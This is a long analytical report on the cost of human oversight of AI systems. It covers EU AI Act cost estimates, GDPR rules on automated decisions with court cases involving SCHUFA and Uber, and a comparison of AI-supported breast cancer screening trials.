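Two hundred hours can be enough if the data scientist monitors the system as a whole rather than reviewing each case. Suppose the system scores loan applicants. The data scientist could spend about 100 hours a year, or two hours a week, on logs and alerts and the other 100 checking a random sample of 300 decisions each quarter. If the system suddenly began refusing far more people from one region, the data scientist would probably see it in the logs. If the overall error rate were 5%, the data scientist could use the year's 1,200 sampled decisions to estimate it at between roughly 4% and 6%.

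The sample would be about as precise for a million decisions as for 100,000, so a fixed yearly cost makes sense for this kind of work. Such sampling corresponds to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. But it does little for an applicant whom the system wrongly refuses, since at 100,000 decisions a year there is a 1.2% chance that anyone checks the refusal.

The estimate does not cover continuous monitoring either. Having one person watch a system around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs about €280,000 at the study's wage. The low figure suits a deployer that can wait until the next weekly check to discover a problem, or one with so few cases that 200 hours is enough to read them all.

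### The Commission's figure for deployers

When the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it treated human oversight mainly as a running cost for "users", whom the final Act calls deployers. It estimated this cost at €5,000 to €8,000 a year where the use of the system required oversight. The Commission took its cost estimates from the study, and the range is based on the same tenth of a full-time job, so it does not independently confirm the study's figure.

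Moving oversight from providers to deployers changed the Commission's total, because its headline estimate of €100 million to €500 million a year for the whole EU covers only providers' duties and excludes human oversight. The omission is large even at the study's low price of €7,764 per unit. Renda and colleagues' figures imply about 39,000 high-risk units in 2025, using their faster forecast of market growth and counting one system in ten as high-risk. Overseeing those units would cost about €300 million.

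The study's market totals also leave out each system's costs after the first year. The study multiplies the yearly cost by the number of units developed in that year, so a system bought in 2022 and still in use in 2025 adds nothing to the 2025 total. Over five years, the data scientist's share of one system would come to €32,000, but the totals include only the first €6,400.

### The price of certifying oversight

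Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of proving compliance separately. In one procedure, a notified body (an independent organisation authorised to assess products) examines a single system. The provider spends 30 hours documenting its oversight measures, which costs €960. The notified body then spends two hours reviewing the documents and four hours testing, which costs €2,400 at €400 an hour and brings the total to €3,360. The study's table lists €1,600 for the notified body, but only €2,400 is consistent with the hours it gives and its overall total of €18,200. If the product already has to pass another inspection, Renda and colleagues expect the provider's documentation and the testing to cost half as much, which would reduce the cost for oversight to €2,080.

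In four hours, an inspector could confirm that the stop button works and that a reviewer can reverse an output, but could not measure how many errors reviewers catch. The experiment with ten recruiters described earlier needed 300 hours.

In the other procedure, the notified body audits the provider's whole quality management system. For a company with 100 employees that has no such system, the study estimates €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and certify a first product, plus €71,400 a year. The yearly sum includes €62,400 labelled "oversight", which pays for a full-time employee to keep the quality system and its documents up to date, not to oversee the AI. The study allows ten times as many hours for maintaining the quality system as for overseeing an AI product, although one quality system can serve several products.

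Under the Commission's proposal, recruitment tools and most other high-risk systems that were not part of an already regulated product needed only the provider's own assessment, so many providers would never pay a notified body.

### Which costs fall with experience

The study forecast that the yearly cost of the five requirements would fall by 36% by 2025, from €29,277 to €18,629 per system. Renda and colleagues derived this fall from an index of how intensively each sector uses data, not from observed changes in cost. They assumed that data-intensive sectors already knew how to comply with similar rules, such as the EU's data protection law. They therefore assumed that the IT industry, at the top of the index, could avoid half the cost from the start and that other sectors would gradually catch up. Transport's assumed saving, for example, rose from less than 6% at the start to 34% by 2025.

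The authors give three examples of costs that shrink with experience: learning what the law requires, obtaining data and correcting errors. Costs of this kind make up little of the oversight estimate. Even if experience eliminated all of the €864 of staff time and the €500 of software, oversight would cost only 18% less. A 36% reduction would also require cutting about 46 of the data scientist's 200 hours, which would mean less oversight unless better tools made up for the lost time.

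A deployer that reviews individual cases can reduce its fixed costs most easily. It can reuse training material and documents, and its second system should be easier to set up than its first. The cost of the reviews is harder to reduce. To save 36% of the €267,000, reviewers would have to spend 3.2 minutes on each case instead of five, or leave 36% of the cases unread.

Reviewers may get faster with practice without missing more errors, and a good record may justify leaving low-risk cases to the system. But these savings depend on what reviewers and auditors learn about a particular system, and the study's index measures only how familiar a sector is with data. Wages are also likely to rise over the years, regardless of experience with compliance.

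Some costs could start higher than the study's estimates. Industry representatives and notified bodies told Renda and colleagues that staff training would be expensive at first but that the cost would fall with practice. The researchers also expected a shortage of notified bodies to push up prices in the early years.

### A dispute over €30 billion

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation claimed that the AI Act would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. The Center belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include technology companies. The Center based its figure on the Commission's study. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) rejected the figure as grossly exaggerated, but CEPS also had an interest, since it was defending its own work for the Commission.

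CEPS suspected that the Center had applied the 17% compliance cost to all European spending on AI, and it was clearly right. In the study's faster forecast, EU spending from 2021 to 2025 comes to about €182 billion, and 17% of that is €31 billion, which matches the Center's estimate. But the main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed to be a tenth of the total, and many companies already do some of what the Act requires. With both corrections, the study's figures for the same five years come to about €2.4 billion.

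CEPS's reply about small businesses is weaker. The Center had written that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS answered that its original numbers were different and that a company would pay the full amount only if it had no quality management system. But the CEPS study gives a first-year cost of up to €401,450 for a company with 100 employees and no such system. The Center's figure fairly describes that worst case, but it is misleading about what most companies would pay.

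CEPS and the Center disagreed about how many systems and companies would bear the cost. CEPS's reply did not change the €7,764 estimate for oversight, and the Center's €30 billion total also assumed a tenth of a data scientist's time. The Center could therefore have greatly overestimated the total cost to the economy while greatly underestimating the cost per system for a deployer that has to review every case.

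### The savings claimed for the Omnibus

The 2021 estimates were still in use four years later. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that changes to the AI Act would save about €297 million to €433 million a year. The document accompanied the proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package that later postponed the high-risk duties.

The largest estimated saving, €223 million, came from no longer requiring companies to ensure that their staff understood AI. The Commission assumed that training staff to meet this requirement cost each of 222,750 companies an extra €1,000 a year. The final law kept a softer version of the duty, so the actual saving is presumably smaller.

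Another €68 million to €204 million came from delaying the high-risk duties until technical standards were ready. To estimate how much more compliance would cost without standards, the European Commission surveyed companies in its AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for preparing early for the Act. A fifth of respondents expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from these answers.

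The average is exactly 34% if one uses 80% for the first group, the midpoint for each of the next two, and zero for everyone who gave no figure. Leaving out that last group raises the average to about 57%. But companies that wanted a delay had a reason to give high figures. Either way, the 34% is a rough guess.

The Commission applied this percentage to its 2021 estimates of what providers spend on compliance and verification. Those estimates leave out deployers' spending on human oversight, so none of the €68 million to €204 million represents reviewers' time. The Commission also noted that deployers would still have to assign trained overseers, and it claimed no saving from that duty.

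The survey answers behind the savings concern AI literacy and missing standards, so they don't show what companies spend each year on overseeing their systems. The document does update the value of an hour of work in the information and communication sector, from €32 in 2021 to about €40. At that rate, the data scientist's 200 hours would cost about €8,000 instead of €6,400.

In March 2026, before the Omnibus became law, *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction*, by the Berlin think tank Jacques Delors Centre, criticised the Commission for counting savings but not costs. For example, the Commission expected companies to save €148,500 a year in total if they no longer had to register systems they judged exempt from the high-risk rules. The paper pointed out that authorities might then spend more on finding and checking such systems. Companies that had already prepared for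 the original deadline might also have to pay to adapt again. The paper added that the Commission could have considered the risks of delay for the people the high-risk rules are meant to protect.

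## Adding a reviewer to avoid rules on automated decisions

The AI Act requires human oversight. Some other laws regulate only decisions that a machine makes without a person, so a company can weigh the cost of complying against the cost of adding a reviewer to avoid their requirements. It may be tempted to use a reviewer who approves everything within seconds, because that is cheaper. Much of the litigation concerns whether such a reviewer is enough to take a decision outside these laws.

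### Decisions "based solely on automated processing"

The best-known rule of this kind is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan or closing a taxi driver's account has such effects, but recommending a film does not.

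A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. People can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind the decision.

Under these exceptions, staff need to handle only the objections. Keeping decisions outside Article 22 altogether requires a person to take part in every one, so the review share is 100%. Triage cannot lower that share, because any significant decision that passes without review is automated.

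The person's part must also be "meaningful". According to guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, summarised in Metikoš's Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), involvement must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, that person should also consider all the relevant data. Baum and Laux note that many people read Article 22 as requiring a human in the loop, but if that person approves everything without thought, the law can still treat the decisions as solely automated.

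### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders scores of how likely people are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision.

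If that argument had succeeded, she might have had no one to ask for an explanation. The lender could have said that its staff made the decision, and it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but maintained that it had not made any decision.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. Such scoring may still be lawful under one of the exceptions to the rules on automated decisions, and the Court of Justice left German courts to decide whether German law provided a valid one.

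A reviewer at the bank therefore does not necessarily protect the agency that supplies the score. The agency's legal position depends partly on how its customers' reviewers work, which it may not be able to observe.

The Court set no numerical threshold for drawing "strongly" on a score. Suppose two banks each receive 1,000 applications from people with low scores. The first refuses 990. The second has loan officers spend 15 minutes on each file, checking payslips and rent payments, and refuses 700. This review costs €10,000 at €40 an hour and gives the second bank much better evidence that its staff make the decisions. The first bank's refusals could all be correct, but the bank would need records of what its staff examined to show that they did more than follow the score.

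Complying with the rules on automated decisions also became more demanding in February 2025, when the Court held, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce their result. The company has to write an explanation that an ordinary applicant can understand, and a complex formula isn't enough. This makes avoiding Article 22 more attractive to companies with complicated models.

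### Uber's and Ola's reviewers

The Dutch cases about drivers contain more detail on what reviewers did. They began because drivers wanted their data and an explanation of decisions by Uber and its Indian competitor Ola. Uber had closed four drivers' accounts because it suspected fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first ruling, software detected potentially fraudulent behaviour, and two employees on Uber's risk team had to agree before the company closed an account.

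Uber described a process in which either of two employees could prevent an account closure, which is a strong design on paper. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's description in March 2021 and found that the decisions were not solely automated.

In a parallel case, however, the court found that Ola's system engaged in automated decision-making when it made deductions from drivers' earnings without human intervention. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said he knew of no earlier case in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22 (UK Human Rights Blog, 2021).

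A month later the same court ordered Uber to reinstate another group of drivers within a week (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The court treated their dismissals as solely automated. But Uber did not appear in court, so the ruling is weak evidence of what a reviewer must do.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the first group's claims in April 2023 and reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's reviewers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises the reasoning. Uber said that one or more people in its risk team in Kraków had manually investigated every case after a fraud signal. The court found that Uber had not shown this work to be much more than symbolic. Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and the court could not point to any case in which the team had contacted a driver after a warning and a temporary block,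 then used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* says the court rejected Uber's attempt to rely on a "human in the loop".

The main change between the two rulings was how much proof the court wanted. Uber would have had a stronger case with records of how long each investigation took, what evidence the employees read, and how often they disagreed with the software. If the employees had dismissed 200 of 1,000 fraud signals, for instance, it would have been difficult to call their work symbolic. A company that relies on human review to avoid Article 22 therefore has to budget for these records as well as the reviewers.

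The appeal concerned the drivers' right to information, so it did not give them their jobs back. *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati, reports that three of the four drivers won on this point. Metikoš explains that in Ola's case, the information had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The court also held that trade secrets could not justify withholding everything.

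Uber then failed to give two of the drivers enough information. By October 2023 it owed €584,000 in penalties, at €4,000 a day, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023). That would pay for 14,600 hours of review at €40 an hour.

Metikoš also criticises the court's holding that the right to information about an algorithm's logic applies only when the decision is solely automated. This gives companies more reason to involve a genuine reviewer, because doing so removes the duty to explain as well as the restriction on automation. Metikoš prefers the broader reading that Austria's data protection authority adopted in 2020, when it granted a request for this information even though the decision was not fully automated. Under that reading, a company may have to pay for explanations as well as human review.

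### The 2026 fine

The largest penalty came from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automated decisions about drivers. The investigation began with a complaint made in 2020 to the French regulator, CNIL, by a French human rights association representing more than 170 drivers. CNIL's statement, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to the "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

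Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber says the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, saying it had deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The decision covers events from 2018 to 2022, and courts often reduce or overturn fines of this size after years of appeals.

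Going by Uber's own figure, an hour's investigation of each of the 126 cases in that category would have cost about €5,000. The fraud suspensions are harder to review, because a platform that suspects fraud wants to block the account immediately. Checking the case the next morning doesn't help if a night without income is already a significant effect. To review suspensions before they start, Uber would need staff at all hours. At €40 an hour, staffing a single desk around the clock costs about €350,000 a year, which is still only about 0.04% of the fine.

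Some decisions are too numerous for this approach. WIE International, a Dutch foundation, has brought a collective claim against Uber on behalf of drivers in seven countries. According to the foundation's summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, Uber breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. Economists working for the foundation made a preliminary estimate that 48% of drivers in a Dutch dataset were earning less per hour than before, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these figures.

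If the claim succeeds, adding a reviewer would hardly be practical. If a platform set a million fares a day and a person spent ten seconds on each, the review would take about 2,800 hours a day and cost around €41 million a year. A court could easily call such a short review symbolic. Passengers would also have to wait for someone to approve each fare. The platform would instead have to rely on one of the exceptions or change how it sets pay.

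### California and the United Kingdom

California's rules specify more precisely what a reviewer must do. The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted them in 2025, and businesses must comply with the part on automated decision-making technology from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making on matters such as loans, housing and jobs. They do not apply if a person knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it and any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

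A business can provide the knowledge through training and the authority through a job description, both of which are mostly fixed costs. The analysis takes time in every case, so a business has the most reason to cut it and a regulator should examine it first.

An earlier, much broader draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, for example by producing a score that a loan officer treats as a key factor. Adding a conscientious reviewer would not necessarily have exempted a system under that draft. The agency removed this wording in 2025. Its estimate of what the rules on automated decisions would cost businesses in the first year fell 83%, from $834 million to $143 million, and it expected the rules to no longer apply to 90% of the businesses originally covered.

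Those businesses may not save the whole difference of $691 million, because some may have to hire reviewers or give existing ones more time. A business that already had people making the decisions saves the full cost of the duties.

California also offers a cheaper way to use human reviewers. A business that automates a significant decision must normally let consumers opt out, but it can instead let them appeal to a human reviewer with the authority to overturn the decision. It then pays for a review only when someone appeals, though it still has to tell people about the technology and explain its use on request.

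The United Kingdom relaxed its rule in February 2026, when the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. If a clerk simply passes on a profile's result, the decision therefore probably still counts as solely automated.

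British companies, however, have less reason to add a reviewer to avoid the rules, because the Act has made automated decisions easier to justify. It keeps strict limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, but most others no longer need a contract, a law or consent. The company must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

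The British government forecast in 2024 that the legislation would add about £10 billion to the economy over ten years. That figure includes digital identity services and new schemes for sharing customer data, so, unlike California's estimate, it cannot be compared with the cost of reviewers.

### No exemption from the AI Act

Even if a reviewer keeps a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, the system can still be high-risk under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system falls under the uses listed in Annex III, because it does not change the system's intended purpose. This applies even when the reviewer has full power to overturn an output. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a legal commentary, also states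 that there is no human-in-the-loop exemption.

The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, but they were still a draft in early December. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reports that the draft is not binding and that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year.

A provider can exempt a listed system under Article 6(3) of the Act, but only because of the task the system performs. The system must do at least one of the following:

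- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for;
- improve finished human work, for example by flagging contradictions in it;
- detect patterns or deviations in past decisions, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim.

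The type and degree of human involvement can help a provider show that the system does only one of these things. But the provider can't label a system low-risk just by requiring a reviewer. According to the draft, a tool that recommends an outcome in a particular case plays a decisive role, so it is not preparatory. A tool that scores or ranks applicants does more than a narrow procedural task. A provider also can't avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into modules that each look harmless, because the Commission would assess them together.

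The exemption is also unavailable if the system profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate things such as their reliability or performance at work. In the draft's example, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in past hiring decisions might qualify for the exemption, but not if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The rule on profiling would exclude most tools that assess individual borrowers or job applicants.

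A provider could avoid the Act by redesigning a tool so that it no longer recommends decisions, but the deployer's staff would then have more work. For example, if a benefits office handles 20,000 claims a year and an official needs six minutes to check each recommendation, the checks cost €80,000 a year. If the tool only finds the relevant rules and the official needs 25 minutes to assess each claim, the cost rises to €333,000. The extra €253,000 is almost nine times the €29,277 a year that Renda and colleagues estimated for meeting all five of the Act's main requirements. The redesign might still be worthwhile if officials make better decisions without a recommendation.

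The exemption also has costs. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), by the compliance software company Secure Privacy, notes that providers who use the exemption must document their assessment and register in a public database.

From December 2027, a lender with a high-risk scoring system may therefore need people for two purposes. It must arrange human oversight under the AI Act, but the Act does not generally require a person to check every output. If the lender also wants to stay outside Article 22 of the GDPR, someone must take a meaningful part in every decision. The same employees can do both jobs, and training them once may cover both laws, but the number needed will usually depend on the work required to stay outside Article 22.

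### When a reviewer costs less than the duties

A hypothetical lender that pays staff €40 an hour can compare token review with the two lawful options. Genuine review takes 12 minutes per application and costs €8. Automating decisions under one of the GDPR's exceptions costs €100,000 a year for legal advice, explanations and testing, plus staff time to handle objections from 3% of applicants, at 40 minutes each. In a token review, an employee spends 15 seconds on each application and approves whatever the system recommends.

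| Decisions a year | Genuine review of all | Automation with objections | Token review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | €40,000 | €104,000 | €833 |
| 14,000 | €112,000 | €111,200 | €2,333 |
| 100,000 | €800,000 | €180,000 | €16,667 |

Adding a genuine reviewer costs less than automation for lenders that make fewer than about 14,000 decisions a year. A lender with 5,000 applications a year saves €64,000, while one with 100,000 spends €620,000 more. The threshold depends heavily on the fixed cost of complying with the rules on automated decisions. If a software supplier provided explanations and testing to all its customers and reduced that cost to €30,000, the threshold would fall to about 4,200 decisions.

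The large lender could instead review only refusals. If it refuses a fifth of applicants, that costs €160,000. But approving a loan also has legal effects, so the lender would still need an exception for its automatic approvals and have to pay some of the fixed cost.

Review can also be worth paying for because it prevents errors. If genuine review of 100,000 applications catches 1,000 more wrong decisions than the objections would, the extra €620,000 comes to €620 per additional error caught. A lender that loses more than that on a wrong decision should choose review even if Article 22 does not require it.

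Token review looks by far the cheapest in the table, but it leaves the lender subject to all the duties it was trying to avoid. At 100,000 decisions, it saves about €163,000 a year compared with lawful automation. A 3.3% yearly chance of a €5 million fine is enough to cancel that saving. For the small lender, which saves about €39,000 compared with genuine review, a 0.8% yearly chance of the same fine is enough. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of Article 22. The lender might also have to pay compensation, legal fees and the cost of redoing its decisions.

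Nobody knows the chance of a fine. Uber was fined six years after the first complaint, and a company that discounts distant costs may take the risk. But a token reviewer leaves evidence, and a company would find it difficult to defend 100,000 logged decisions of 15 seconds each, with no overrides, as meaningful involvement.

Experience lowers the cost of this strategy less than it does where triage is allowed. A person must review every decision, so the lender can't reduce the share it reviews as its system improves. Better software can shorten each review, but shorter reviews make it harder to prove that the reviewer made a difference. If the lender grows from 100,000 to 200,000 applications, the cost of genuine review doubles to €1.6 million, while the cost of automation with objections rises only from €180,000 to €260,000.

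## Breast cancer screening: dividing the reading between radiologists and AI

A lender that wants to stay outside Article 22 needs one person to take a real part in each decision, while European breast screening programmes usually use two radiologists. In standard double reading, the two separately examine each woman's mammograms (X-ray images of the breasts). If neither sees anything suspicious, she needs no follow-up before the next screening round. If either does, radiologists normally discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to recall her for further tests, such as an ultrasound scan or a biopsy.

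Nearly all the mammograms that radiologists read in screening are from women without breast cancer. Norway's programme recalled 3.2% of the women it screened in 2024 and found cancer in 0.63% (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026, *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI in screen-reading mammograms?*). With two readings per woman, that is more than 300 readings for each cancer found. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection in the UK breast screening programme* (Hill and Roadevin, 2026) cites a 29% shortfall of consultant radiologists in the United Kingdom. Screening programmes therefore have good reason to look for readings they could do without. They can also find out which readings those are more easily than most deployers of AI could, because many missed cancers cause symptoms within a few years.

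### Three ways to use the software

The AI systems in these programmes score each examination by how likely it is to show cancer. In a triage design, one radiologist reads the images with low scores and two read those with high scores. In another design, one radiologist reads every image with AI as the second reader, and radiologists discuss the case further if either flags it as suspicious. The most radical design lets the software clear the lowest-risk images without anyone looking at them.

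The table excludes readings at consensus meetings. Its triage figure comes from a Swedish trial, and its last row assumes that the software clears 57% of images, as in a German simulation.

| Design | Readings per 1,000 women | Human checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 2,000 | Two radiologists on every image; consensus meeting |
| Triage to one or two readers | about 1,080 | One radiologist on every image, two on high-risk images; consensus meeting |
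| AI as second reader | 1,000 | One radiologist on every image; consensus meeting |
| AI clears low-risk images | about 870 | Nobody on cleared images; two radiologists on the rest; consensus meeting |

Using AI for triage or as the second reader keeps the review share at 100%, because a person still examines every woman's images before she gets a result. Both designs save time by reducing the number of human readings per image. The review share falls only when AI clears images that no person has read.

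Disagreements between the radiologist and the AI can limit the reduction in workload. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) simulated AI as the second reader for 275,900 examinations. The share that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%, so the human workload fell by 30% to 45% instead of by half. But the design has done well at finding cancer. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study in which two radiologists and an AI system assessed the same women's images. One radiologist plus AI found 261 cancers, while the two radiologists found 250.

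### The MASAI trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a randomised trial at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the trial assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the Transpara software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up 7.2% of the total. For roughly the riskiest 1%, radiologists were told to recall the woman unless the software had obviously made a mistake.

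Radiologists could see the score from the start. The software also marked suspicious spots on the images, but radiologists were supposed to keep these marks hidden until they had finished their own reading. The recruitment tool described earlier hides its scores to prevent anchoring, whereas MASAI's designers wanted a little anchoring. They hoped that a low score would make radiologists less likely to raise a false alarm and that a high score would make them look more carefully.

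The trial's main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the rates, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* summarises the final results.

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
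|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Consensus meetings | 2,023 | 1,958 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. False positives hardly changed.

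The interval cancer rate shows whether fewer readings led to more missed cancers. Under a criterion set in advance, AI-supported screening would be acceptable if the trial could rule out a rise of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit of 18% narrowly meets the criterion. MASAI is therefore good evidence that this design misses at most slightly more cancers than double reading, but weak evidence that it misses fewer.

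Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. This increase needs careful interpretation because the AI group had 420 cancers in total, including interval cancers, and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, so chance may explain some of the 65 extra cases. Others are probably cancers that double reading would have found in a later round, and finding them earlier is a benefit. Some may be overdiagnoses, meaning cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The number of low-grade in situ cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not rise, but low-grade invasive cancers rose from 67 to 100, so results from the next screening round would be useful.

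The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the highest-risk category, despite the instruction to recall all of them except where the software was obviously wrong, so they evidently did not just follow the software. If they had accepted all these warnings, recalls would have risen by about 400, or more than a third.

MASAI tested the scores, the marks and the single reading together, so it can't show how much each contributed. A programme that buys the same software but turns off the marks might find fewer cancers. All the women also came from one region, the trial used one brand of mammography machine, and most of the radiologists were experienced.

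### Evidence from Germany and Denmark

PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women, covers far more sites and machines. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every examination, with or without AI, so PRAIM did not test whether AI could reduce the number of readings. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. Its maker, Vara, employed some of the paper's authors. The software also had a "safety net" that showed an alert and marked the suspicious area if a radiologist was about to clear an image the software had rated highly suspicious.

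Radiologists in the AI group saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times, finding 204 cancers as a result. This is an unusually clear measure of what software can add after a person has judged independently. It is harder to say how many of the rejected alerts were right, because the study has not yet followed the women for long enough.

After statistical adjustment, detection was 17.6% higher with AI, at 6.7 per 1,000 women against 5.7, and the recall rate was about the same. Without adjustment, detection was only 8% higher, at 6.4 against 6.0, and the recall rate was 16% higher. The adjustment was needed because radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and some used it for the images tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones. Eisemann and colleagues tested their adjustment in several ways and got similar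 answers each time, but a study in which radiologists choose the cases can't establish the size of the effect as well as MASAI, which used random assignment.

Denmark's Capital Region began routinely using AI to triage screening mammograms in November 2021. One radiologist read the mammograms that the software rated as likely to be normal, and two read the rest. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared 58,246 women screened in the next 11 months with 60,751 screened in the year or so before. Only one radiologist read the mammograms of 66.9% of the later group, according to RSNA's *AI Detects More Breast Cancers with Fewer False Positives* (2024), and the number of readings fell by a third. The cancer detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the false-positive rate fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

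But the typical gap between screenings had also grown, from 845 to 993 days. The gap and the detection rate both rose by about 18%. Cancers had five more months to grow, which could explain much or all of the rise in detection. The longer gap is a less convincing explanation for the fall in false positives or the larger share of invasive cancers that were small. The Danish results show that a large public service can operate with a third fewer readings, but they are poor evidence that AI found the extra cancers, and they don't include interval cancers.

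### Setting the saved time against the other costs

Lyth, Gialias and colleagues (2025), in *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis*, use figures from Linköping University Hospital, where a radiologist costs €79 an hour and reads the mammograms of 29 women in that time, or about €2.70 per reading. The AI licence costs €1.90 per woman, so the software has to replace most of a reading per woman to pay for itself.

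The hospital in Linköping has two radiologists read the 30% of examinations with the highest AI scores, which saves 700 readings per 1,000 women. This saves about €1,900, the same as the AI licences cost. Over a lifetime of screening, Lyth and colleagues estimate a saving of €20,703 per 1,000 women and a licence cost of €20,840.

In the model, AI still saves €59,320 per 1,000 women overall, because treating cancer costs less when doctors find it early. The model assumes that AI roughly halves the number of interval cancers. MASAI's final results, published later, showed a fall of 12% that could easily be due to chance, so this saving looks much too large. The model also leaves out the cost of integrating and monitoring the software.

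Hill and Roadevin do include those costs. Using data from a pilot in the National Health Service (NHS), they allow £3.89 (about €4.50) per woman for IT, governance and staff time spent on implementing and overseeing the software. This is almost twice the £2.02 they allow for the licence fee.

The next table applies these prices to a hypothetical programme that screens 50,000 women a year. It uses MASAI's results for readings and recalls, Linköping's prices for radiologists, licences and recalls (€371 each), and the NHS figure for IT and oversight.

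| | Yearly cost or saving |
|---|---|
| 46,000 fewer readings | −€125,000 |
| AI licences | +€95,000 |
| IT, governance and oversight | +€224,000 |
| 75 more recalls | +€28,000 |
| Net cost | €222,000 |

The programme saves almost 1,600 hours of radiologists' time but still spends more than before. At MASAI's rates, it also finds about 71 more cancers a year, at a cost of roughly €3,100 each. Many health services would consider that a bargain, but they would be paying for better screening, not saving money on oversight. If the programme could avoid all IT and oversight costs, it would roughly break even.

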